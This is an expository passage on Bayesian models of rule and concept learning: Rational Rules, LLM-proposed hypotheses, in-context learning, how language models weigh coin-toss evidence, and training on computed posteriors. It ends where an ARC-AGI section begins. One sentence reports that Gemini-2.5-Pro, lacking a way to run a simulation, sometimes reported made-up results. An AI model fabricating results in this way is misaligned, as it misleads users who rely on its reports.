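Networks that learn from synthetic data keep their prior knowledge in weights, where nobody can read it. Explicit rules are easy to read, but Winston's program and candidate elimination, two early rule learners, gained nothing from examples that already fitted, and a single wrong label could make candidate elimination discard the right rule permanently. The rules themselves don't cause these weaknesses, because a rule can have a probability like any other hypothesis, and evidence can then raise or lower that probability by degrees.

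### A grammar that favors short rules

*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) presents a model called Rational Rules, which is built on this idea. Each rule resembles a dictionary entry, with one or more senses joined by "or". Each sense is a list of conditions joined by "and". A grammar generates the rules through a series of random choices.

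1. Add a sense, or stop.
2. Within each sense, add a condition, or stop.
3. For each condition, pick a feature, such as color.
4. Pick a value for that feature, such as red.

A rule's prior probability is the probability of making exactly the choices that produce it. Longer rules need more choices, so their priors are lower. Nobody has to assign priors by hand, and the grammar can produce rules of any length.

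Goodman and colleagues had no reason to prefer any particular probability of stopping, so they averaged over all of them. The chance of adding one item and then stopping is then 1/6. Suppose toy blocks are red or blue, large or small, and bricks or wedges. The rule "red" has one sense (1/6) with one condition (1/6), which uses one of three features (1/3) and one of two values (1/2). Multiplying these gives a prior of 1/216. The same calculation gives "red, or small and a wedge" a prior of 1/345,600, so the short rule starts 1,600 times as probable as the long one.

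The likelihood allows for exceptions, and no finite number of them can reduce a rule's probability to zero. Each example that a rule gets wrong multiplies the rule's probability by e^(−b), where b is a number the researcher sets. An exception cuts the probability to about a third if b is 1, and to about 1/148 if b is 5.

### One exception against a longer rule

Suppose a teacher shows five blocks. A large red brick and a small red wedge are in the concept, and a large blue wedge and a small blue brick are not. The fifth block, a small blue wedge, is in the concept. The rule "red" gets all but the fifth right, and the rule "red, or small and a wedge" gets all five right. The table compares only these two rules, with b set to 5.

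| Examples so far | Odds |
|---|---|
| None, or only the first four blocks | 1,600 to 1 for "red" |
| All five blocks | 11 to 1 for "red" |
| The small blue wedge a second time | 14 to 1 for the longer rule |
| The small blue wedge a third time | 2,000 to 1 for the longer rule |

Candidate elimination would have rejected "red" after the first small blue wedge. Rational Rules treats that block as a probable exception until it appears again. If the teacher says the second time that the small blue wedge is not in the concept, each rule is wrong about one label and the odds return to 1,600 to 1.

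Blocks that both rules classify correctly still don't change the rules' relative probability, because the model's likelihood depends only on the labels. Goodman and colleagues point out that strong sampling would introduce the size principle. "Red" covers four of the eight kinds of block and the longer rule covers five, so each positive example that fits both would then favor "red" by 5 to 4.

### How closely the model matches people

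One of the model's tests used nine objects from a much-repeated 1978 experiment. Each object has four yes-or-no features. Five objects belong to category A and four to category B. Two one-feature rules each classify seven of the nine correctly, and a rule with two senses and four conditions classifies all nine correctly. When Goodman and colleagues set b to 1, each of the two simple rules had a posterior of 23%. When they set b to 6, the complex rule had the highest posterior, at 6%, each simple rule had about 3%, and many other rules shared the rest.

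People who had learned the nine objects then classified them again along with seven new ones. The model's R² with their answers was 0.98. One of the new objects has the typical category A value on every feature, and people put it in A 82% of the time, more often than most of the objects they had studied. Psychologists had long taken this effect as evidence against rules, because all objects that satisfy a definition are equally good members. The model reproduced the effect, giving this object a 95% chance of belonging to A, because a learner that is unsure which definition is right will be most confident about objects that satisfy nearly all the probable ones.

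Two older models had fitted the same answers about as well (0.98 and 0.96), so the result doesn't favor Rational Rules over them. But Rational Rules needed only one adjustable parameter, while the older models needed at least four.

The model also predicted which concepts people find hard. In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied six ways to divide eight objects, each with three yes-or-no features, into two equal groups. People find a division easiest to learn when one feature determines the group, harder when they have to combine two, harder still for three of the other types, and hardest when no short rule helps. With b at 3, the model's error rates were 0%, 17%, about 24% for the three middle types, and 48%. With b at 1, it wrongly predicted that the two-feature type would be harder than the middle three.

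In this model, repeating the whole set of examples has the same effect as raising b. The model therefore predicts that people will start with simple, imperfect rules and move to complex, accurate ones. People did this in an experiment where two features each predicted the category fairly well and a combination of two others predicted it perfectly. The R² between the model's predictions and people's answers was 0.69 after one round of training and 0.95 at the end.

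In most of these experiments people had studied at least half of all the possible objects, which is far from learning from a few examples. Goodman and colleagues therefore showed 47 students only a few drawings of amoebas that varied in seven yes-or-no features. Three to six of the amoebas belonged to an invented species and two did not. The students then classified all 128 possible amoebas. Most of their answers fitted rules with only one or two features. One student's answers matched a one-feature rule 97% of the time, although that rule misclassified one of the five examples and another one-feature rule fitted all five. When the researchers fitted b and a level of random error to each set of answers, the proportion of "yes" answers closely tracked the model's probabilities.

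People may favor simple rules even more than Rational Rules predicts. Lake and colleagues trained a network to imitate Rational Rules and then tuned it on the answers of 96 adults to four of Shepard's concepts, the same method they used to correct the number-game model. The tuned network predicted new people's answers better than Rational Rules did, and after the first round of training it relied more on single features. In a harder task, where the rule was "the largest blue object in the set", some people also accepted other blue objects. The tuned network reproduced this tendency toward the simpler rule "blue".

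### More rules than anyone could search

Rules about four features are few enough for a computer to sample. In richer languages, which can compare objects or repeat a step, the number of possible rules quickly becomes unmanageable. A language with 28 symbols has about 17 million sequences of five symbols and 3 × 10^14 of ten, although many of these are ungrammatical. A learner can use Bayes' rule to weigh the rules it has already thought of, but not to come up with new ones.

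In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) tested how well people learn 100 rules that turn one list of numbers into another. One rule repeats every element, so 9, 2 becomes 9, 9, 2, 2. Nearly everyone learned it within three examples. Another rule outputs the third, second and first elements, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh elements. About half of the participants never found it. Across all 100 rules, the 389 participants, most of whom had little or no programming experience, gave the right list 52% of the time.

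A conventional search that examined 500,000 candidate programs after each example did about as well as people. But people typically answered within 15 seconds, and three quarters of them within 30. If considering a candidate takes half a second to a second, someone who takes 30 seconds to answer can consider only 30 to 60 candidates.

Rule and colleagues' system, MPL, searched over ways of revising programs. Its eight operations included storing the examples unchanged, and comparing several stored examples and replacing the parts that differ with a variable. Each operation made a large change that depended on the data, so the system needed fewer steps. With 5,000 steps per example it learned at least 84% as many rules as with 500,000, while the conventional search did much worse. Even with 20 steps, its learning rate was within the range of individual people. It did poorly on tasks where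 its operations didn't help, such as reversing a list or adding up its elements, which most people can do.

### Asking a language model for candidates

Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, used a language model to propose candidate rules. The method has four steps.

1. Give the language model the examples and ask it to describe the hidden concept in words. Repeat this to get up to about 100 descriptions, and remove duplicates.
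2. Have a language model translate each description into a short Python program, so that a computer can check which things it covers.
3. Weigh each description by its prior and by how well its program fits the examples.
4. Predict new cases by adding up the weights of the descriptions that cover them, as in hypothesis averaging.

For the number game, the likelihood combined the size principle with a small chance that an example was a random number from 1 to 100. The simplest prior was the probability that a small language model gave to each rule's wording. Ellis also fitted a prior to people's judgments and tested it on held-out judgments.

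With 50 to 100 proposals, the method closely fitted the answers of Tenenbaum's eight participants, whereas Tenenbaum had listed over 5,000 hypotheses by hand. The fit was poor when the language model made its proposals without seeing the examples, and clearly worse with hypotheses in Python than in English. When Ellis asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, directly whether each number belonged, its answers were quite unlike people's.

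Ellis then turned to 112 logical concepts, such as "the largest blue object", that about 1,600 people had tried to learn from batches of one to five shapes. With 100 proposals per batch and a prior fitted to people, the method's R² was 0.81. A strong conventional program did slightly worse with about a billion proposals, although its designer had chosen its 28 primitives for these concepts. Those primitives could not express "shapes with the majority color" or "shapes with the least common color", two new concepts that Ellis tested on 16 more people. People learned both quickly, as his method predicted. It predicted two batches for the majority color and four for the least common color, which people learned in three.

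With a short list, any concept the language model never proposes has a probability of zero, whatever the examples. Candidate elimination also cannot learn a concept outside its hypothesis space, but a researcher can at least write down what that space contains.

### A small pool, revised after each example

Ellis's method drew fresh proposals for each batch and kept all the old ones. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, keep only a small pool of hypotheses and revise it as examples arrive. Each hypothesis consists of an English description, on which the prior depends, and a Python program, on which the likelihood depends. For number concepts, each additional word in the description divides the prior by e, or about 2.7, so a five-word description starts about 20 times less probable than a two-word one.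 The researchers first set the chance that an example is mislabeled at 1 in 100, so each example a program gets wrong makes its likelihood 99 times smaller than if it had got that example right. They later fitted this chance to human answers.

After each new example, the method does the following.

1. It shows the language model (mainly GPT-4) the examples so far and the current pool, and asks for new or revised hypotheses.
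2. It weighs the old and new hypotheses by prior and likelihood.
3. It draws the next pool at random in proportion to the weights. Improbable hypotheses tend to disappear, and probable ones may appear several times.

Statisticians call this procedure sequential Monte Carlo, and with a large enough pool it approximates Bayes' rule. Goodman and colleagues had already suggested a similar idea, that each person probably holds one or a few rules drawn from the posterior.

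Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on 250 list rules, the 100 above and 150 harder ones. With five proposals after each example, it matched people's average accuracy on each rule far better than Rule and colleagues' system did with 500,000. Processing all the examples at once, instead of in sequence, made the fit worse. The method also best matched people's example-by-example learning curves on 70 of the 100 easier rules. Rule and colleagues' system was the best match on about half of the other 30, and the version that processed all the examples at once was the best match on the rest.

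The contrast between 5 and 500,000 exaggerates the gain. Rule and colleagues had shown that their system needs far fewer than 500,000 steps to perform respectably, and they had designed it for the 100 easier rules. The two counts are also not equivalent, because one proposal from GPT-4 takes vastly more computation than one step of a symbolic search. The learner does have to examine fewer hypotheses, and that is the relevant measure for a theory of how people manage with so few hypotheses.

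### The same seven numbers in a different order

The order of the examples affects which concept people infer, although it doesn't change the result of Bayes' rule. In a 2017 study, Thaker, Tenenbaum and Gershman showed participants seven members of a number concept one at a time. Those who saw 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39 tended to settle on numbers around 30. Those who saw 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39 tended to settle on multiples of three and to ignore the 31.

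A small pool of hypotheses can produce this effect. In the first order, "multiples of three" fails on one of the first two examples, so it probably drops out of the pool and can return only if the language model proposes it again. In the second order, the rule has fitted five examples before the 31 appears. The 31 counts as one exception and lowers the rule's weight, but few other hypotheses are left to replace it.

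Piriyakulkij and colleagues' method reproduced the difference between the two orders. People who had to remember three unrelated numbers during the task stuck more firmly to their first idea, and shrinking the model's pool from 70 hypotheses to 20 had the same effect. Thaker and colleagues' earlier model of this experiment also used a limited pool, but the newer method fitted people better with less computation. A model with enough memory to follow Bayes' rule exactly would not have reproduced the effect.

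### Zendo: choosing the next example

Zendo is a board game in which players build scenes from colored pieces to discover a secret rule, such as "the majority of blocks are red". In the version that psychologists used, the player first sees one scene that follows the rule, then builds seven more and learns whether each follows it. Finally, the player classifies eight test scenes. The player has to choose the examples, like the children who picked a picture and asked whether a new word applied to it.

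A pool of weighted hypotheses helps the player find scenes on which the probable rules disagree. The program prompts a language model for candidate scenes and builds the one with the highest expected information gain, the one expected to change the probabilities most.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), compared two versions of this player. One assumed that rules have no exceptions, and the other allowed "fuzzy" rules, which hold only with some probability. The last column of the table shows how well each version predicted which rules and kinds of test scene people found difficult.

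| Player | Correct out of 8 | R² with people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.26 | |
| Strict rules | 6.55 | 0.10 |
| Fuzzy rules | 5.35 | 0.57 |
| Language model alone | 4.60 | 0.25 |

The version that allowed for exceptions resembled people but learned less than the other version, which was a poor model of them. The secret rules in Zendo have no exceptions, so allowing for them could only slow learning. People may allow for exceptions anyway because most regularities outside a game are imperfect. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found a similar conflict in their 2026 model, whose match with people improved with more computation up to a point and then worsened. Ellis could also make his method slightly more accurate than people on logical concepts by fitting its prior for accuracy, but it then predicted their answers less well.

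A good fit to human answers is therefore not a reason to choose a learner when the goal is accuracy. For accuracy in Zendo, one would keep the strict version, use a large pool, and try to remove the effect of order. If the labels contained mistakes, the strict version would lose its advantage.

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) tested a version of the same method on a harder game. The player sees rendered pictures instead of text and wins only by stating the exact rule with no more than 30 examples. The Bayesian player won 14% to 27% of games, depending on which of four vision-language models supplied the proposals. People won 73%, though they played only six of the 28 rules. A program with a vision system trained on the scenes and a ready-made language for the rules won 92%, so the examples contained enough information.

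The Bayesian weighing helped some of these models and hurt others. Qwen3.8 won 16% of games with it and 9% when it played from a prompt alone, but GPT-5 mini won 14% with it and 36% without. Yet with all four models, the Bayesian player correctly predicted whether a scene would follow the rule 76% to 81% of the time, while people were right only 54% of the time. Averaging over several nearly correct rules gives good predictions without producing the correct one. People's low score may also partly reflect skill, because the most informative scene to build is one whose label the player cannot predict.

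### When the right rule is never proposed

Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, looked for the step at which such methods go wrong. They used the 100 easier list rules and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their program has no prior or posterior. It prompts the model for 64 hypotheses in words, has it condense them to eight, generates several Python programs for each, and corrects those that fail on the examples. This can take 257 calls to the model per prediction. The final programs gave the right list 49% of the time, close to people's 52%. Programs that GPT-4o wrote directly from the examples were right 36% of the time.

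Most failures began with the proposals. The 64 hypotheses included the correct rule in only 46% of trials. Condensing them to eight lost the correct rule in about a quarter of those trials, leaving it in 35% of all trials. When the correct rule was among the eight, the program passed the test 96% of the time. Later corrections seldom helped if the rule had never been proposed, and only 4% of wrong hypotheses led to a program that fitted all the examples.

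Even the successes are less reliable than they look, because each trial tested the program on a single new list, and a wrong rule can easily give the right answer for one list. According to another language model, which compared the programs with the correct description and could make mistakes too, 45% of those that passed did not implement the true rule. A Bayesian learner would have weighed the surviving candidates instead of picking those with the best score. It could have recovered some of the rules lost in the condensing step, but none that GPT-4o had failed to propose.

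Newer models may propose better hypotheses, but that would not settle how much the learner knew beforehand. GPT-4 had read an enormous amount of text and code before it saw its first list of numbers, including, no doubt, many programs that sort, reverse and filter lists. The number game also appears in textbooks. Five proposals are enough partly because of this earlier data, just as one drawing of a letter was enough for networks that had trained on thousands of other characters. Rule and colleagues' system also had help from its designers, in the form of eight operations that anyone can inspect, whereas nobody can list what GPT-4 contributes.

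Some results limit this objection. GPT-4 had the same knowledge when it answered on its own, but it matched people much less well, so weighing the hypotheses adds something. Ellis's method also predicted that people would quickly learn two color concepts that were not in the earlier experiments. Adults, too, bring years of language and experience to these tasks. But a language model's knowledge comes from far more text than any child hears, and Ellis acknowledges that he does not explain how people propose hypotheses or how they acquire that ability. Piriyakulkij and colleagues add that their method cannot learn a concept that the language model does not already understand. The experiments support a theory of how an adult might choose among ideas that come readily to mind, but they do not show where a child gets such ideas or how many examples that takes.

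## Coin tosses in a prompt: whether language models add up evidence

Ellis's method used a language model only to propose rules, and a separate program weighed them. A language model can also do the whole task. Given a prompt with a few examples and a new case, it continues the text with an answer. Researchers call this in-context learning. Training has ended by then, so the examples do not change the model's weights. They affect the answer only because the model computes each word from the text before it.

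OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in the 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made this ability widely known. Given the prompt "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Peru:", such a model will usually continue with "Lima", although the prompt never mentions capitals. GPT-3 was a purely statistical system, trained only to predict text, yet it could pick up a task from a few examples.

A language model sees these few examples after training on far more text than any child hears. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which appears in several experiments below, on about 15 trillion tokens. BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, limited entrants to its main track in 2025 to 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 13. Since tokens are a little shorter than words, Llama 3.1 was trained on about 100,000 times as much. This ratio compares only exposure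 to language, and a child also learns by looking, touching and acting.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

In 2021 Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is an implicit form of Bayesian inference. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to work out what kind of document it is, whether a recipe, a court ruling or a list of capitals. During training it learns many such latent concepts. A prompt with examples is an unusual document, but the same skill can identify the concept that the examples share. In the notation of the earlier sections,

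P(answer | prompt) = sum of P(answer | concept) × P(concept | prompt) over every concept

This is the same hypothesis averaging as in the number game. The examples for France and Japan fit both "capital" and "largest city". If a model gave these concepts probabilities of 70% and 30%, it would continue "Australia:" with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%. Adding "Turkey: Ankara" to the prompt would nearly rule out "largest city", because Turkey's largest city is Istanbul. Nobody can write down the model's hypothesis space or its prior. Both come from the training text, which makes pretraining a kind of meta-learning.

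Simple copying could produce some of the same behavior. Language models contain induction heads, components that find earlier appearances of the current word and copy whatever followed it. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) compared the two explanations using Llama-3.1-8B. They arranged 16 unrelated nouns in a grid or a ring and gave the model long random walks, in which each word was followed by one of its neighbors. A model that copies needs only the word pairs it has already seen to predict the next word, but one that has inferred the layout should represent the whole grid or ring.

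When the prompt mixed walks from both layouts equally, the researchers could recover each layout from a separate set of directions in the model's internal activity. Copying pairs would more likely have produced a single blend. They then transplanted activity from a run on one layout into a run on the other. The predictions switched to the first layout and even favored connections that had never appeared in the second prompt. But those connections had almost certainly appeared in the first prompt, where the transplanted activity came from, which weakens this evidence against copying. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model probably uses both mechanisms.

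### Evidence that grows more slowly than the examples

If in-context learning is Bayesian, the number of examples should have a predictable effect. As in the number game, each independent example that favors one concept by the same factor multiplies its odds by that factor, so the logarithm of the odds grows in proportion to the number of examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a formula in which it grows more slowly:

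log odds after N examples = b + γ × N^(1 − α)

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, γ is the strength of the first example, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly later examples lose strength. When α is 0, the formula is ordinary Bayesian updating. If b is −6 and γ is 1, the concept reaches even odds after 6 examples when α is 0, and after 36 when α is 0.5. When α is 0.5, the concept's probability is 2% after 4 examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64, so the model seems to learn little for a long time and then changes its answers quickly.

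Most of the tests used personalities, such as narcissistic or psychopathic ones. Each example in the prompt was a question about whether the model would make a certain statement, followed by the answer that fitted the personality. With up to 128 examples, Llama-3.1-8B's answers followed the predicted S-shaped curve. Activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activity, shifted the curve as a change in the prior would. The correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's answers was 0.98. Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B showed similar patterns.

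The 0.98 is better evidence about steering than about the examples, because the researchers tested the formula on steering strengths they had not used to fit it. They also built the slowing growth into the formula, based on earlier measurements. The good fit shows that this assumption works for these models, but not why evidence accumulates this way.

The slowing is not necessarily a mistake. Two questions about manipulating people overlap, as some of MYCIN's clues do, so a careful Bayesian would give the second answer less weight. Testing whether a language model adds up evidence correctly requires examples known to be independent and a question with an exact answer.

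### One head in two tosses, twenty in forty

A coin meets both requirements. Suppose its chance of landing heads is unknown, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. After k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses gives an estimate of 2/4, or 50%, and twenty heads in forty give 21/42, also 50%. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 60% but the second only to 51%. If instead the next sixteen tosses include twelve heads, the estimates rise to 70% and 57%.

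*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the content of a belief, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the prediction counts for. For an ideal reasoner, the weight equals the number of tosses behind the prediction. The same prediction can rest on few tosses or many, so a test that only checks a model's current answer cannot detect a wrong weight. People have trouble with weight too. In 1992 the psychologists Griffin and Tversky found that people's confidence depends more on how extreme the evidence is than on how much of it there is.

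To measure how much weight a model gives old tosses, Li and colleagues gave it some tosses and then sixteen new ones, and varied the proportion of heads in each set. An ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses raises its answer by 7.8 percentage points if the old proportion rises by 10 points, and by 2.0 points if the new proportion does. The old tosses count four times as much as the sixteen new ones, so their weight is 4 × 16 = 64. The ratio is the same even if a model understates every change by the same factor.

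### What 64 tosses are worth

The experiment covered nine open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. They ranged from 8 billion to 397 billion weights. The prompt described a coin with a fixed unknown probability of heads and independent tosses. It then either listed all 64 tosses in order or gave only the numbers of heads and tails. An ideal reasoner learns the same thing from both. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The questions included how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses and the probability that the next toss would be heads. The table shows how many tosses the evidence was worth in each case, where the right answer is always 64.

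| Model | Next 100 tosses: listed | Next 100 tosses: summarized | Next toss: listed | Next toss: summarized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Gemma-3-27B | No usable answer | No usable answer | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
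| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models gave listed tosses a weight of between 20 and 53, and summarized tosses a weight of between 9 and 151. Larger models were no closer on average to the correct weight of 64. When asked about the next toss, the three largest did treat the two forms almost alike, but they gave both too little weight, between 21 and 32.

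The errors also affected answers that had looked correct. The researchers chose cases in which a list and a summary led to estimates within two percentage points of each other, then added the same sixteen tosses to both. Among the six smaller models, only Qwen3-32B changed both estimates by the same amount. In four others, the estimate from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one from the list, while in Qwen3.8-27B the estimate from the list moved 2.5 times as far. A chatbot that replaces a long conversation with a summary could therefore give the same answer at first, but later change it too much or too little in response to new evidence.

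Even the layout of the tosses affected Llama-3.1-8B's prediction of the next symbol. Sixteen new tosses had no effect when they followed the original 64 on the same line, but almost twice the effect they should have had when they were on a new line. The model also gave inconsistent answers to different kinds of question. When the listed proportion of heads rose by 10 points, its probability for heads as the next symbol rose by 7.4 points, but its estimate for the next 100 tosses rose by only 0.2.

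Li and colleagues propose that the models read the tosses in the prompt again for each answer, rather than storing a count of the evidence, and that the weight comes from that reading. They tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by hiding the first 48 of 64 listed tosses from the later stages of the computation. The model had already processed the last 16 with the first 48 in view, so a stored count could have survived, but the weight fell from 14 to 4 tosses.

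In another test, the researchers changed the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B once, so that the models predicted heads as if they had seen a different set of tosses. After sixteen real tosses, at most 12% of the change remained in Llama and 24% in Qwen3-8B, but a passage of the same length about a town library left it in place. These two models seem to give little weight to a prediction that isn't based on tosses in the prompt. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the artificial change lasted at least as well as the effect of real tosses. Most of that model's layers carry a running state forward from word to word, which might explain the difference, but the experiment can't separate this from other differences between the models.

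### One toss per message

In a conversation, evidence usually arrives a little at a time. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips, in separate messages, to each of seven language models. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 3 billion to 70 billion weights. After each partial sequence, the researchers asked the model to predict the next flip and recorded the probability it gave to heads. The coin's true chance of heads was 25%, 50% or 75%.

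All the models generally shifted their probabilities in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Smaller models tended to stay too close to 50%. Larger models distinguished the three coins better but often went too far toward 0% or 100%. After 75 heads in 100 flips, the right probability of heads is 76/102, or about 75%.

The wording may explain part of this overshoot, as with the yes-or-no questions put to o1-mini in the number game. The best guess for the next flip of that coin is always "heads", so a large model might put nearly all its probability on "heads" even if it has judged the coin's bias correctly.

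Another task in BayesBench is closer to concept learning. The models saw up to 50 film ratings by one person and had to decide which of four types of viewer the person was, then predict that person's rating of another film. The film titles were hidden, so knowledge of films could not help. Samanta and colleagues measured how far each model's probabilities were from those of a Bayesian reasoner, on a scale from 0 for identical to 100 for no overlap. Llama's 70-billion version was closer than its 3-billion version on the type of viewer (45 versus 61), but it was worse at turning those probabilities into probabilities for the rating, where its distance was 53 versus 28. Some distance was unavoidable, because the models received only each type's average ratings, while the Bayesian reasoner had the full distributions.

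### Writing the counts down first

Li and colleagues found that the results for coins changed when Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B could reason in writing before they answered. When these models answered immediately, 64 tosses were worth between 16 and 107. After written reasoning, 64 tosses were worth between 58 and 67, whether the prompt listed the tosses or summarized them.

The written reasoning shows how this happened. The models counted the old heads and tails, added the new ones, and calculated one proportion from the total. If they miscounted, the answer usually followed the wrong count. In 179 of the 183 cases where Qwen3.8-27B's mistake made a difference, its answer matched the count it had written. The procedure is also slow. A typical answer for a list of 64 tosses followed by 16 new ones took about 1,900 to 11,000 tokens, depending on the model.

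Three newer commercial models did well with little or no visible reasoning, but they had to be tested with a different prompt format, so their figures are not directly comparable with those in the table. Gemini 4 Argon gave the evidence a weight of 58 to 64, whether it came as a list or a summary. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, gave both forms a weight of 66 after a short reasoning step. GPT-6 Sol gave a list a weight of 67 to 72 and a summary only 39 to 49. The failures found in the nine open models are therefore not common to all language models, but outsiders cannot see what the commercial models compute before they reply.

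Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect of reasoning on a harder problem. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt specified the prior, the properties of each class and how each experiment worked. The model chose experiments one at a time and updated its probabilities after each result. Without reasoning, five open models (Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B) gave the correct class a final probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian experimenter did. The two Gemma models and Qwen-3.6 also had a reasoning mode, and with it their probabilities were almost exactly right. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips.

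In a more complicated version, no formula gives the likelihoods, so the learner has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini-2.5-Pro identified the need for simulation, but when it had no way to run one, it sometimes reported made-up results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as the ideal experimenter.

The researchers also checked for contradictory probabilities, and the results fit the idea that models do not carry stored beliefs around. Probabilities of 60% and 50% for two mutually exclusive outcomes, for example, are contradictory because they add up to more than 100%. The researchers asked Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-2.5-32B about related events in separate conversations. In nearly every kind of test, more than half of the sets of answers contained an inconsistency. When the questions came in one conversation, so that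 the earlier answers were available to the model, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma.

Reasoning helps most when the prompt contains the information needed to apply Bayes' rule. The protein-world prompts included every hypothesis and probability. The coin prompts included the tosses, and the formula is standard. Li and colleagues also tested a prompt that left out some of the necessary information. It included a source's claim about the coin and how often the source had been right before, but not what to expect when the source was wrong. The three reasoning models handled this omission differently. After sixteen tosses, Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the claim and used only the tosses. Qwen3-32B usually calculated the probability that the source was right. Qwen3.5-122B mostly split its answers between ignoring the claim and mixing it with the tosses. A child hearing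 "fep" for the first time has even less information, because nobody has supplied the candidate meanings.

### Training on answers that a program computed

Written reasoning uses thousands of tokens, so another approach is to train a model to give better probabilities immediately. Correct answers to train on are hard to find. A mathematics problem has one answer that a computer can check, but the right response to "How strong is this player, given these four results?" is a range of possible strengths, each with its own probability. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) produce such answers in four steps in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

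1. A language model invents a situation, such as a sports tournament with a few known results, and some questions about it.
2. A language model translates the situation into a probabilistic program, which specifies the hidden quantities, their priors and how they produce the results.
3. A computer runs the program to find the posterior for each question, expressed as probabilities for the whole numbers from 0 to 100.
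4. The training procedure adjusts a second language model so that its probabilities for those numbers move toward the posterior.

For example, if the program gives 36 a probability of 20% and 37 a probability of 15%, the model learns to give them the same probabilities. Training only on the average would teach it to give one number with complete confidence.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B on more than 10,000 such situations. On sports questions with patterns of results that had not appeared in training, the R² between Llama's estimates and people's rose from 0.51 to 0.78. An earlier system, in which a language model writes a probabilistic program for each situation and a computer runs it, reached 0.77. Training on sports alone also brought Llama's estimates about health care closer to the programs' answers.

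The model's confidence also became more accurate. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the average gap between Llama's confidence and its actual success rate fell from 28 to 11 percentage points. Training on averages alone reduced it only to 22. A standard correction that rescales a model's confidence after training did about as well, reducing the original model's gap to 10, and combining the two methods reduced it to 7. Llama's exam score barely changed, rising from 60.0% to 61.2%.

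These posteriors are correct only under the assumptions in the programs, and a language model wrote the programs. Reasonable people could disagree about how much luck affects a tennis match, and the question does not settle it. Zhang and colleagues found close agreement when they compared some of their programs with published ones, but they acknowledge the need for stronger checks. Most of their tests also measured only the model's current answer, not whether that answer has the right weight. The test that came closest to measuring this used a series of eight situations in which the results for a player named Jamal gradually improved. The untrained model's estimate of his strength leveled off near the end, while the trained model's kept rising, as the program's did.

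A study of flight recommendations suggests why computed answers can be better to train on than true ones. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveler prefers. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Gemma-2 9B that an earlier team had trained on this task. One version learned from the traveler's actual choices, and the other from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong. On new travelers, the version trained on actual choices agreed with the ideal assistant 69% of the time, and the other version 84%.

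The second version had an advantage because it was trained to agree with the ideal assistant, so its mistakes are more revealing than its agreement. When it disagreed with the ideal assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%. For the version trained on true choices, the figures were 48% and 26%. In the early rounds, the evidence often can't determine which flight the traveler will choose, so the true answer contains information that no learner could have had. The ideal assistant's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far, and a model can learn that relationship from examples. Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read the traveler's likely preferences more accurately from the second version's internal activity. Transferring that activity into the other version brought its recommendations closer to the ideal assistant's, but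 they still did not fully match.

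## ARC-AGI: working out an unfamiliar rule from a few demonstrations

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle has a few demonstrations, each a pair of colored grids, one "before" and one "after". The same hidden rule turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. Unlike the models in the coin experiments, which had a fixed quantity to estimate, the solver has to work out what kind of rule to look for. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colors. The benchmark is now called ARC-AGI, after artificial general intelligence, and has had three versions.

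### A puzzle worked through

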